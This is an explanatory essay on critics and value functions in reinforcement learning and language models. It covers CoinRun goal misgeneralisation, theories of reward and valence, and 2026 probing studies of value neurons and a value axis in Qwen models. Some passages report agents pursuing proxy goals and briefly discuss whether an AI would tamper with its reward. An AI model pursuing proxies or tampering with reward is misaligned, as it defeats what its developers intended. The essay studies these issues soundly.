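An agent that forecast reward perfectly would also refuse a drug that lowered its total reward. Refusing a drug would show that value and reward disagree only if the drug brought a higher total, with an endless supply and no bad effects. Many people would probably still refuse it. People's refusal of real drugs shows only that they act on a forecast of total reward, whatever the next reward would be.

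Further training could bring the forecast closer to the reward, though Byrnes argues in *Reward Function Design* that shaping desires too much and shaping them too little carry different dangers.

### What the CoinRun agent learned to value

Video games allow a stricter test, because researchers write the reward themselves and can read the critic's output. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and buzzsaws to collect a coin at the right end. Only the coin gives reward, and a program generates new levels endlessly.

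*Understanding RL Vision* (2020) examined what the critic of a CoinRun agent responded to. The agent was a single network that took in one image of the game and produced both a policy and a value. Since only the coin gave any reward, the value amounted to a discounted probability of finishing the level. The researchers used *attribution*, which estimates how much each part of an image raises or lowers an output, and found that coins raised the value and buzzsaws lowered it.

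Attribution also explained some of the critic's mistakes. At one point, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape next to a wall for a coin. At another point, it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw.

To check their interpretation of the network, the researchers edited its weights to make it blind to buzzsaws. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed because of them in 32.20% of levels, so the edited agent must still have detected them some other way. The method depended on varied training. An agent trained on only 100 levels seemed to have memorized how long each level lasted, and its value estimate rose smoothly as time passed.

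On this evidence the agent appeared to value coins, but the coin had always been at the end of the level, so training didn't distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a slightly different version of the game and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The network from the 2020 study did the same on levels with randomly placed coins.

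This is the standard example of goal misgeneralisation. The reward function was correct and the agent kept its skills, but it pursued something that had coincided with the reward only in training. The agent's reward falls, unlike in specification gaming.

Counting coins is a poor way to detect the problem, because an agent running to the end of a level will bump into many coins on the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent.

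Langosco and colleagues then compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The value was much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's value peaked just before the wall, so an agent that followed its critic would have stopped there or come back, but this agent ran on through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The actor had learned to run right even where the critic's value fell, and while the critic had learned to value the wall, neither had learned to value the coin.

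The actor and critic could respond differently to new situations because this actor does not use the critic's output when it acts. In Byrnes's account, the critic's score determines what a person does, so reading the critic would predict the person's choice, whereas at the CoinRun wall it would have predicted the wrong one.

Another of their experiments shows how an agent can learn to pursue a means as an end. The agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having, but only for the chest it would open. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, including those it had no chest for, before opening the last chest. It sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory.

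### Why training leaves the goal open

Ordinary training does little to prevent this because it maximizes average reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) points out that an agent with the wrong goal can be almost optimal if the situations that would expose it are rare. If the coin is somewhere unusual in one level out of a thousand, an agent that always misses it there loses only 0.1% of the available reward. The paper proposes training for the worst case instead, by minimizing the agent's largest expected *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and the return the agent gets. A policy that ignores the coin then does badly, however rare the levels that expose it are.

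Adding variety to training helps too. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of a level learned to find them anywhere in the level. These remedies were easy to choose because the researchers already knew that the coin's position was the problem.

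It is hard to predict which feature an agent will learn to pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young found the opposite in different mazes, where shape usually mattered more than colour (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

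Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes, some with one goal and some with two in succession, and then offered them 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although training had never required them to rank objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score and converted the differences between scores into probabilities with the same formula that reward models use. Under this formula, an agent that chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C equally often should choose A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

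Features of the first goal kept some of their value after training on the second, even when the second goal did not share them. When the goals shared a feature, the agents learned much less about the second goal's new features. Reversing the order of training could therefore change the final preferences considerably. Two agents can finish training on the same reward function and still evaluate new objects differently, so a developer who looks only at the last stage of training may predict the wrong preferences. However, the scores summarise behaviour, and the networks might not compute anything like them.

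### What a value function is about

The CoinRun critic was supposed to forecast coins, but it is less clear what a person's value function is supposed to forecast, since nobody wrote down a reward function for people. De Font-Reaulx calls this the puzzle of reward. Whatever serves as reward in people has to be simple enough for an innate signal to deliver, because it drives learning. It also has to be what people are ultimately trying to achieve, and few things seem to meet both requirements.

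*Nativism* identifies reward with innate signals triggered by, for example, rich food, sex and bodily harm. Everything else gets its value by predicting those signals. This suits TD learning well, but it implies that people pursue science and love only to get more of the signals, and that the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produces them. de Font-Reaulx objects that people treat behaviour of this kind, such as compulsive scrolling through bad news, as a disorder, and can resist it when they think about it.

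On the *goal-based view*, reward is the satisfaction of whatever people want for its own sake, including acquired goals such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. This avoids the problem of the button, but it doesn't explain where the goals come from. If people learn new goals, that learning presumably has an aim, which a final goal was supposed to supply. A wish to prove a theorem also plays a very different role from the taste of sugar, which can train an animal that can't reflect.

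In De Font-Reaulx's own view, *evidentialism*, the mind uses the reward signal to estimate a separate, hidden quantity that he calls basic value. He compares this to sight. Light on the retina changes a person's estimate of how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree, not the retina. Similarly, a pleasant taste is evidence that eating something is worthwhile. An artificial stimulus to the reward system would then be like an optical illusion, which a person can discount after learning how it works. Reasoning can also change an evaluation, as when someone wants a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

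This explains the drug case differently from Byrnes's account, in which the person refuses because the value function happens to score the plan badly. For an evidentialist, the person may also be right to refuse, because the pleasure of the drug is misleading evidence about what is worth doing. The forum post *reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values* takes a similar position. One reader responded with the example of a sadist who enjoys hurting people but does not endorse it and avoids doing it.

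TD learning can work on this view without any explicit reasoning about evidence. Let u be the basic value of a step and o the signal the agent receives. De Font-Reaulx's condition is that the signal be right on average:

E[o | s, a, s′] = u(s, a, s′)

If the agent uses o in place of r in the TD update, its estimates will converge on the correct values. The proof assumes that the agent stores a separate estimate for each state and doesn't generalize between states. Noise in the signal averages out, so if a meal has a basic value of 1 and the signal is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, the estimate still settles around 1.

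More experience does not correct systematic error in the signal. De Font-Reaulx's example is an agent whose target is healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar. If a doughnut has a basic value of −0.2 but gives an average signal of 0.8, eating more doughnuts moves the agent's estimate towards 0.8, not −0.2. The agent would need other evidence, such as the calorie label, which plain TD learning cannot use.

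The sugar case also raises a difficulty for evidentialism. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size, and doesn't claim that it exists out in the world. But if sugar drives someone's motivation, it is unclear what makes it true that this person is aiming at health on misleading evidence rather than aiming at sugar. Second thoughts about the doughnut are some indication that the aim is health, but a nativist could attribute them to another innate signal, such as one for feeling well.

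CoinRun meets the convergence condition, because the reward signal was exactly what the designers intended, but the critic still learned to assign high value to the wall. A neural network does not store a separate value for each state. It estimates the values of unseen states from the states it was trained on, so a correct reward signal does not guarantee correct values everywhere.

De Font-Reaulx suggests that a rational, evidentialist AI agent wouldn't tamper with its reward, because that would create false evidence about its target. This applies only to agents that treat reward as evidence. In the standard formulation of reinforcement learning, the reward both trains the agent and defines its target.

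### Language models without critics

Early RLHF mostly used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an actor-critic algorithm. Lambert explains that the critic is an extra copy of the language model that predicts the return at each token. A researcher with access to the critic could track its predictions through an answer, much as others tracked the CoinRun critic's predictions through a level.

*Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) reported that most people deployed only the policy, and that the critic, or value model, was usually unavailable because whoever trained it had not saved or released it. The paper proposed using the critic to search through possible continuations. The critic's score would then help decide what the model writes, which is closer to how Byrnes describes it.

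*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers largely stopped training critics after DeepSeek-R1 reasoned well when trained with GRPO, which doesn't use a critic. They gave up critics because critics take memory, complicate the code and often forecast badly. But GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, so it penalizes a good step in a failed solution as much as the mistake that ruined it. A critic can distinguish the two, though errors in its forecasts can push training in the wrong direction.

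Interest in critics has recently revived. Wei and colleagues compared PPO, which uses a critic, with GRPO, which doesn't, in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few attempts, and GRPO caught up or overtook it when each update used many. GRPO had at least caught up by about 1,000 attempts per update on short mathematics problems, but needed about 2,000 on long command-line tasks. Some future language models may well have critics again, particularly for long tasks where attempts take a lot of computation.

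Even then, the critic's forecasts might not match anything in the policy. Wei and colleagues gave their critics information hidden from the policy, including the reference answers to the mathematics problems. A critic with the answer can detect that a solution is going wrong when the policy lacks the information to do so.

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that training without a critic still involves value. Training updates the weights by sending a signal backwards through the network. They prove that, if choosing a token were a smooth operation, this signal would on average equal the *value gradient*, which is how much the expected return would change if the model's internal state changed slightly. Real models pick discrete tokens, so the match is only approximate, and the bound on the error is looser where the model is less certain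 of the next token. The match may help explain why GRPO works as well as it does. However, the backward signal exists only during training, when the reward for the finished answer is already known, so a deployed model, which only runs forwards, does not compute it.

Many language models in use therefore have no critic, either because training never included one or because the developer discarded it. Any evaluation they do must happen inside the policy, where researchers have begun to find signals that might serve as an implicit critic.

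## When an internal state counts as an evaluation

A language model that reads about a bowl of ice cream probably has activations that represent it as cold, sweet and white. To find an implicit critic, researchers have to distinguish these from any activations that represent the ice cream as good. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to define an *evaluative representation* as one that represents how favourable something is to the model in its current context, rather than what the thing is like.

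Representing a property is easy to confuse with evaluating something as good, because the two often go together. If an agent likes cold food, its activations for "cold" will be strongest for the food it likes and will predict what it chooses. But if the agent gets a toothache, it will no longer evaluate ice cream as good, even though it still represents it as cold.

The philosopher Julia Haas argues in *The Evaluative Mind* that minds compute with representations of facts and also with representations of those facts as better or worse. What makes a particular state one kind or the other is a separate question.

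### Tracking and motivating

In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin proposes two candidate conditions, besides consciousness, for *valenced experience*, meaning experience that feels good or bad. The conditions concern a state's function, or what causes it and what it causes, so a system could meet both without feeling anything.

The input condition is that the state tracks how good or bad something is. This is not enough by itself, because a system can only track goodness by tracking some property that a neutral observer could also describe. For example, a fruit-sorting machine measures sugar, which usually goes with how good the fruit is to eat. The machine's reading therefore tracks how good the fruit is, but it is still only a measurement of sugar.

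The output condition is that the state motivates an action that implies a stance towards the thing, to a degree that depends on some feature of the state, such as its strength. Which actions imply a stance depends on what the agent is evaluating. Butlin gives these examples:

| What the agent evaluates | Positive stance | Negative stance |
|---|---|---|
| An action, such as touching a bruise | Repeating or continuing it | Stopping or refraining |
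| A state, such as seeing a beautiful view | Pursuing it | Avoiding it |
| A stimulus, such as a rearing cobra | Approaching it | Withdrawing from it |

The action can come later, if the state causes the agent to learn to repeat something or avoid it. The thing being evaluated can also be imaginary, as when someone pictures an evening at the gym and finds the thought unappealing. Butlin tentatively adds that valenced experiences influence further thinking rather than causing actions directly.

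### "This is good" or "more of this"

Philosophers disagree about the content of pleasant and unpleasant states. According to *evaluativism*, the content is roughly "this is good" or "this is bad", which can be true or false. According to *imperativism*, it is a command, roughly "more of this" or "less of this", which can be obeyed or ignored but can't be true or false.

In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) defends evaluativism. He thinks that *valence*, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state, represents adaptive value, or how much something helps or harms an organism's biological fitness. He argues, for example, that when someone fears a grizzly bear, the brain's quick assessment of the danger triggers an urge to run and, separately, an unpleasant feeling. The urge already supplies the command to get away, so the unpleasantness must be something else. Imperativists, who think valence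 is a command, can reply that the unpleasantness is a command to have less of the experience itself. But Carruthers points out that if valence is behind every decision, this reply would imply that people only ever act to get certain experiences for themselves.

Martínez and Barlassina, in *The informational profile of valence*, defend imperativism by comparing how much a state reveals about the world with how much it reveals about behaviour. They measure this by the average reduction in uncertainty, which can be counted in bits. Take an animal that finds good food half the time, is hungry half the time, and eats only when it is hungry and the food is good. Two states it might have are:

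- A, which is on whenever the food is good. It carries 1 bit of information about the food and 0.31 bits about whether the animal will eat.
- B, which is on only when the food is good and the animal is hungry. It carries 0.31 bits about the food and 0.81 bits about whether the animal will eat.

On this measure, A is a description and B is a command. Martínez and Barlassina argue that valence is like B, because it comes late in processing, after the brain has combined information about the world with the animal's goals. They accept that the measure is fallible. Carruthers allows that valence might be both a description and a command, but he thinks a theory that leaves out the description is incomplete.

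Butlin sets this dispute aside. Both camps agree that valence influences decisions and learning, and researchers can look for that influence without knowing which camp is right. If a researcher switched on either A or B in a hungry animal facing bad food, the animal would presumably eat.

The dispute does affect whether an evaluation can be mistaken. The CoinRun critic gave a high value to the wall at the end of the level, and it is natural to call that an error. The value can be an error in that sense if it means "this is good", but if it means "more of this", it is at worst a command that the agent would do better to ignore.

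### Three tests

Gilg and colleagues, whose work Butlin supervised, tested for three properties in a direction in language models' activations that they call a preference vector. Suppose, for example, that an agent chooses between desserts, and a researcher has found a direction in its activations that seems to represent how good each dessert is.

In a *prediction test*, the researcher takes a reading for each dessert and checks whether the readings predict the agent's choices, including choices between kinds of dessert that weren't used to find the direction. If they do, the match is unlikely to be due to chance. But the direction could still represent a description such as "cold" rather than an evaluation, because coldness would also predict the choices of an agent that likes cold food.

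Gilg and colleagues control for this by fitting the same kind of probe to a text encoder, a separate network that converts a text into numbers representing its content. If the probe on the model's own activations predicts choices better than the probe on the encoder, the content of the text probably isn't the whole explanation. The comparison is imperfect because the encoder may also carry some evaluative information, and the model may simply represent the options in more detail.

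A *revaluation test* keeps the dessert the same but changes how the agent evaluates it, for instance by giving the agent a toothache. The reading for "good" should then fall, while the reading for "cold" should not change.

*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes an experiment much like Byrnes's example of the salt-deprived animal. Rats had been getting a spray of very salty water whenever a stick popped out. Experimenters then injected them with chemicals that produce a feeling of severe salt deprivation. Almost at once the rats began running to the stick and gnawing it, even though the spray no longer came. A brain signal that went from low to high after the injection would be a candidate for the stick's value, while one that stayed the same might represent the stick or the taste.

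A changed reading could still reflect the change in context rather than the change in evaluation. A state that represents "cold food in a sore mouth" would also respond to the toothache, even though it only describes the situation. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't keep every descriptive feature of the context fixed.

A real evaluation can also fail this test because it is out of date. In another experiment, rats had to learn by experience that sugar water is especially good when they are hungry. Until then, a signal for the value of sugar water might not have changed with hunger.

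In a *steering test*, the researcher alters only the state. If the agent's choices change, the state affects them and doesn't just record a preference produced elsewhere in the network. The CoinRun critic would fail this test because the trained actor ran without using the critic's output.

But descriptions affect choices too. If the researcher adds "cold" to the activations for soup, an agent that likes cold food may start choosing soup. To tell a description from an evaluation, the researcher can repeat the steering once the toothache has started. Adding "cold" should now make the agent less likely to choose soup, while adding "good" should still make it more likely.

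Even this would not exclude every alternative, because steering might make one option more prominent in the text without making it more attractive. Gilg and colleagues say they can't rule out all explanations of this kind. If steering has no effect, the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, or the network may store the same information in several places. If one direction passes the test, others may pass it too.

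Motivation can show in effort as well as choice. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports a 2026 experiment that presented writing tasks as competition entries with various outcomes attached. Models did not seem to work better for the outcomes they said they preferred. They were capable of better work, since calling them "world-class" instead of "skilled" changed the quality of their essays and grant abstracts. Perhaps what the models said was a poor guide to their evaluations, or perhaps their evaluations affect which task they pick but not how well they do it, which tests based only on choices would miss.

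All three tests also assume that an evaluation is a state separate from the agent's descriptions. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) disputes the common view that agents first describe the world and then evaluate it, and proposes that an agent's goals shape how it represents its situation. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) argues that values can also lie in how an agent divides up the possibilities. For example, someone with a nut allergy might sort every menu into dishes with nuts and dishes without. The sorting reflects what matters to that person, even if it contains no score. A search for a good–bad direction could miss such an evaluation.

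### Five hard cases

Someone who has walked the same route for years may turn left at a junction out of habit. Butlin uses this as a contrast, because turning left neither approaches nor avoids the junction and so implies no stance towards it. The habit would still pass two of the tests, since a brain state for "I am at the junction" predicts the turn, and producing that state artificially would presumably cause it. But it would fail the revaluation test, because the state can stay exactly as it was if the walker moves house and learns to turn right. If the walker instead turned left because of a pleasant thought about the bakery on that street, the turn would imply a positive stance towards the bakery.

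During training, the reward arrives only after a feedforward network has finished processing an input, so the network can't have evaluated the input on the basis of that reward. Butlin credits Andy Han, a researcher at New York University, with the slogan that models don't see reward.

The argument assumes that any experience would have to occur while the network is processing an input. Someone who counted the training program as part of the agent could object that the combined system does have a state that picks out the last action and leads the system to repeat it. The argument also rules out only evaluations caused by the reward. The network may have learned to anticipate reward, and that anticipation would occur during processing.

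*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) provides some evidence for this in an agent from Google DeepMind with a more elaborate design. The agent never received its present or past rewards as an input, but the researchers still found units in a map of its internal states that distinguished rewarding states from others with a balanced accuracy above 75%, where guessing would give 50%. This supports the input condition, but the output condition would need a separate test.

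Some transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do receive rewards as inputs. Butlin's example is algorithm distillation, in which researchers train a transformer on records of the observations, actions and rewards of other agents learning by trial and error. Like the bandit network with a memory, the trained transformer can use its past actions and rewards to improve at a new task without any change to its weights.

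The timing argument does not apply here, so a reward could cause an evaluation, but it is less clear whether it does. The transformer learned to predict what a learning agent would do next, and it may use a low reward only to predict that agent's next move. To meet Butlin's conditions, it would need an internal state that represents the earlier action as bad and makes the transformer less likely to repeat it.

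AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, is a better candidate. It searches ahead much as AlphaZero does, and its value network estimates the chance of winning from a position that might arise. A high estimate makes the program more likely to play the moves that lead to that position. The estimate therefore meets the output condition, because it picks out an imagined state and makes the program pursue or avoid it. This happens after training, with no reward or learning. Butlin (2023) had earlier argued that systems that search ahead in this way may count as acting for reasons.

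The last case is a deep Q-network, a design that DeepMind used to play Atari games. It takes in the screen and outputs an action value for every possible move, perhaps 2.1 for left, 3.4 for right and 0.5 for firing. The program then usually makes the move with the highest number. Butlin thinks these outputs are more like feelings of motivation than valenced experiences, because they come at the end of the evaluation and don't feed into further thinking.

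This verdict depends both on the requirement that he marked with a question mark and on what surrounds the network. If a designer added a search that used the same numbers to compare sequences of moves, the numbers would become inputs to further processing, even though the network itself had not changed.

It is unclear whether the 3.4 is an instruction to go right or a description of going right as worth 3.4. According to the abstract of Butlin's *Directive Content* (2020), nobody knows what determines which it is. The answer may not matter for the functional question. Butlin's earlier poster, *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, lists the action values of reinforcement learning among the evaluative representations found below the level of the whole person. A deep Q-network's outputs can therefore be evaluations in the functional sense and still be poor candidates for valenced experience.

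### Whether anything can be good for a machine

These verdicts assume that things can be good or bad for an AI system. Some people would say this is true only of living things, because they have to keep themselves alive. For example, a bacterium dies if it finds no sugar, but AlphaGo keeps running as before after it loses a game.

*Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, raises a related worry that systems like AlphaGo have no "skin in the game". It argues that a genuine mind's goals must be made up of its parts' goals, not merely served by the parts. A volunteer club's goals come from what its members want, so they shift when members join or leave. A corporation still aims at profit after it replaces an employee, and AlphaGo looks more like the corporation.

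Butlin replies that animals have valenced experiences about things that do nothing to keep them alive, such as reproduction. A non-living system could replicate the internal processes behind those experiences. If conscious experience depends on what happens inside a system, the lack of a living body would not rule it out.

Defenders of the objection can reply that reproduction matters to an animal because the animal is a living thing, even if mating doesn't help it survive. They can also deny that experience depends only on internal processes that a computer could copy. Carruthers's theory creates a further difficulty, because it ties valence to adaptive value, and a Go program has no biological fitness for its states to represent.

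The functional claim requires much less. AlphaGo's estimates of its chance of winning at Go guide its moves, whether or not winning benefits the program. *How's it going* (Han, 2026) uses "functional welfare" in a similarly limited sense, to mean how well things are going for a system's goals as far as its behaviour is concerned, and makes no claim about consciousness or moral status.

Animals too may have evaluations that they do not consciously experience. Carruthers argues that valence need not be conscious, since an unconscious state's valence can draw attention to the state and make it conscious. Butlin discusses experiments in which rats seem to have both conscious and unconscious evaluative representations. If he is right, a state in a rat could pass all three tests without the rat feeling it.

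## Estimates of success inside language models

Three studies from 2026 each report a signal inside language models that seems to reflect how well the model's current attempt is going, and so might serve as an implicit critic. The researchers used very different methods, and it isn't obvious that they all found the same signal.

### Value neurons

One approach is to add a critic to a model that has already been trained. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) had a model attempt problems, mainly in mathematics, and gave it a reward of 1 for a correct final answer or 0 for a wrong one. They then trained the critic, a probe consisting of a small two-layer network, to predict that reward from the activations at one layer.

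The probe learns by TD, one token at a time. The reward comes only at the end, so until then the TD error is almost exactly the change in the forecast from one token to the next (the discount is 0.99999). At the last token, the error is the reward minus the forecast, so if the forecast is 0.8 and the answer is wrong, the error is −0.8. These errors update only the probe, not the language model's weights.

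Xu and colleagues then read the probe at the end of the problem, before the model had written any of its answer. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a problem the model will solve above one it will get wrong, which is 0.5 for guessing. Next they removed the probe's inputs, starting with those it weighted least, without retraining it. The AUC hardly changed even when fewer than 1% of the inputs were left, which would be fewer than 35 in a layer of 3,500 numbers.

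They call the remaining inputs *value neurons*, each of which is one number in the layer's activation vector. The pattern held in models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families. The same value neurons also tended to appear across different kinds of task. In one layer of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the top 1% for school mathematics and the top 1% for science questions shared more than 60% of their combined members. Two random sets of that size would share about 0.5%.

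The value neurons predict success only modestly well. Their average AUC across four small models and two test sets was 0.67, compared with 0.52 for asking the models how confident they were and 0.62 for using the length of the question. In the smallest model, question length did better than the value neurons on both test sets. Xu and colleagues also used whichever level of pruning worked best, which slightly inflates their method's results. One of the test sets has only 500 problems, with a fifth of them held back for testing, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

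Given the length result, the probe may partly be measuring how hard the question is, since long questions tend to be harder. When Xu and colleagues instead read the value neurons at the end of the finished answer, on another set of problems, the AUC was mostly above 0.8, so the probe can probably also detect something about the attempt.

### Deleting the value neurons

Xu and colleagues tested whether a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model needs these neurons by setting 1% of a layer's activations to zero while it worked on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. The intact model solved 75.2% of the problems.

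| Layer changed | Solved with value neurons zeroed | Solved with random 1% zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% |

The model clearly depends on these few numbers, but that doesn't show that it depends on a forecast. A student who lost all sense of how an exam was going would still get some questions right, whereas the model solved almost nothing with layer 5 altered. Everything later in the network also builds on these early layers, so deleting a number that many later computations use would wreck the model whatever that number represented.

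Random neurons are a weak control, since most of them may matter very little. Xu and colleagues therefore tried four stronger controls in layer 2, targeting parts of the network that other researchers had singled out as unusual or important. Removing "massive activations", a few values far larger than the rest, did no harm on MATH500. The most damaging control removed "rogue dimensions", which distort comparisons between activations, and lowered accuracy by 9.4 percentage points, compared with 38.2 for zeroing the value neurons. Zeroing the value neurons lowered accuracy less on multiple-choice science questions, from 82.2% to 66.2%, but a damaged model can still guess some of those answers correctly.

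So the value neurons are unusually important, even compared with other important neurons. A more informative experiment would change the forecast without destroying it, for example by giving the model a hard problem and setting its value neurons to the levels they have on an easy one. If these neurons encode a forecast, the model should become more confident and perhaps check its work less, while keeping most of its ability.

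Xu and colleagues also looked for neurons that carry the TD error and called them *dopamine neurons*. They trained a second probe to predict how far the model's chances of success had risen or fallen with each paragraph, and pruned it in the same way. Again, a small set of neurons was enough to make the prediction. In one example, a model with a low initial forecast reached a key conclusion at about the 200th token, and neuron 1517 of layer 5 spiked. In another, the model started with a high forecast and made a mistake between the 300th and 400th tokens, and the same neuron's activation dipped.

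When three models each wrote four candidates for every paragraph and this second probe picked one, they solved an average of 72.3% of MATH500, against 66.1% with random choice and 67.3% with the best alternative method. This evidence doesn't fully support the name "dopamine". In an animal, the prediction error helps the brain learn, but a deployed language model's weights stay fixed when neuron 1517 spikes. And the neuron might respond to something that comes with progress, such as the wording of a conclusion, rather than to progress itself.

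### A guessing game

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used a game, rather than right and wrong answers, to look for an estimate of whether the model's current approach will achieve its goal.

A player receives a paragraph and has to rewrite it to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash or mentioning a musical instrument. The only feedback is +1 or −1. After a success or five failures, the player moves on to a new paragraph with the same criterion. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 such games in the style of Qwen3-8B, the model they were studying, so that they could decide when the player worked out the criterion and began to succeed every time.

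Qwen3-8B then read the games while the researchers recorded its activations. They used the first paragraph after the discovery and split it at the token that met the criterion. In their example the criterion is a dash, and the player writes "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The words before the dash go in one group and the words after it in the other. The *value axis* is the difference between the two groups' average activations:

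v = average over games of [mean h after the criterion is met − mean h before it is met]

The researchers measure a new text along the axis by averaging the cosine between v and each token's activations. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

At layers 21 and 22, the axis separated "before" tokens from "after" tokens with an AUC above 0.95 for 25 criteria that the researchers had not used to build it, so it doesn't depend on dashes or musical instruments. But words near the end of a paragraph differ from words near the beginning in other ways, including position, and this test can't show whether the axis reflects those differences.

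The game also doesn't match the usual meaning of value, which is a forecast of success. By the paragraph in question, the player has worked out the criterion and is about to meet it, so a good forecast would already be high at "I just" and would hardly change at the dash. The player actually meets the criterion at the dash. An axis built this way might represent having succeeded more than expecting to succeed, so the evidence from other tasks matters a great deal.

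### Confidence, second thoughts and buggy code

Jiang and colleagues had the model answer 455 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and then asked whether it thought its answer was correct. The axis read higher for "yes" than for "no". When they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, the pattern reversed, so the axis does not simply respond to agreement. It also separated confident cases from unconfident ones in the last ten tokens before the model replied, with an AUC above 0.75. It is not obvious why an axis that only registered completed tasks would do this.

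Readings on the axis were also lower, on average, in answers that contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "I made a mistake" than in answers without such phrases. The reading dropped sharply just before the model backtracked.

The researchers took 225 correct solutions to programming problems and damaged each one in several ways. The correct version generally had a higher reading after the point of damage. The gap was largest when they shuffled the lines, at about one standard deviation, and next largest when they replaced variable names with single letters. It was smaller for real bugs and syntax errors.

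This ordering is odd for an estimate of success, because bugs stop a program from working and one-letter variable names don't. Jiang and colleagues reasonably suggest that bugs are harder to detect because the code around them looks normal. But the reading for one-letter names implies that the axis partly responds to whether code looks well written. Readability might be part of the model's goal, or conventional code might be easier for it to predict.

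Steering the model, by adding the axis to its activations at layer 21 or subtracting it, gave clearer results. Adding the axis made the model more likely to say that a half-finished solution would turn out correct and less likely to backtrack. Subtracting it had the opposite effect. On programming problems, adding the axis led the model to write shorter solutions with fewer comments and type hints (notes on what kind of data a function expects), while subtracting it led the model to add rambling comments about its reasoning. The effects were similar at several neighbouring layers.

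One would expect these effects from a signal that helps a model choose between persisting and changing course, but they don't show that the signal is accurate. A model that backtracks less will solve more problems if its low estimates of success were wrong, and fewer if they were right.

Jiang and colleagues also multiplied the axis by the matrix the model uses to turn activations into words, to find the tokens the axis makes more likely. The top 30 include Chinese expressions for "figure out a way", "go further" and "bonus points", and the researchers describe many of the 30 as encouraging. But the two highest-ranked tokens mean "other problems" and "omission", so it is easy to read too much into this evidence.

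The researchers acknowledge that they studied mainly one fairly small model, tested situations where they already had strong expectations, and could have built the axis in other, equally reasonable ways. They didn't establish whether the axis comes from pretraining or later training.

### Training a preference for a word

Later training can change what the axis responds to. Jiang and colleagues used DPO to make 50 versions of Qwen3-8B, each trained to pick one favourite word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. The rate at which the models chose their word rose from 27% to 88%. The researchers then placed each option in the assistant's reply and measured its reading on the axis. The favourite had the highest reading in 21% of trials before the training, which is about chance, and in 36.2% afterwards.

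The DPO objective does not include the axis, so this change is a by-product of training. It also appeared when the assistant's text used the favourite word in a natural sentence. The reading on that word rose about 25 times as much as the readings on words the model had not been trained to prefer. Training a model to avoid a word had a weaker effect in the other direction, raising the share of trials in which that word had the lowest reading from 21.9% to 27.3%.

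The axis still predicted the models' choices poorly. The models picked their favourite word almost nine times in ten, but the axis ranked it top in little more than a third of trials. The reading also barely changed when the word appeared in the user's list rather than in the assistant's reply, which suggests the axis reflects the assistant's confidence in what it is doing more than any liking for the word.

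More strangely, the training also affected how the models wrote code. The researchers asked the trained models to solve coding problems and include a particular word in function and variable names. With the favourite word, the models wrote fewer lines, comments and type hints, much as they did under upward steering. With other words, their style hardly changed, and with a word they had learned to avoid, they explained more. One model that had learned to prefer "vase" solved a problem about ants on a plank without comments when the function's name included "vase", but wrote several lines of comments when the name included "candle".

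If the axis estimates success, DPO has made the estimate worse, because a word that has no bearing on whether a program works now makes the model behave as if the work were going well. As with the CoinRun critic, the training signal was correct for the lists of words, but the learned evaluation generalised to tasks where it made no sense. Developers often train on preferences about tone and format. The experiment raises the possibility that such training also affects how readily a model explains or checks unrelated work, although the researchers measured style, not errors.

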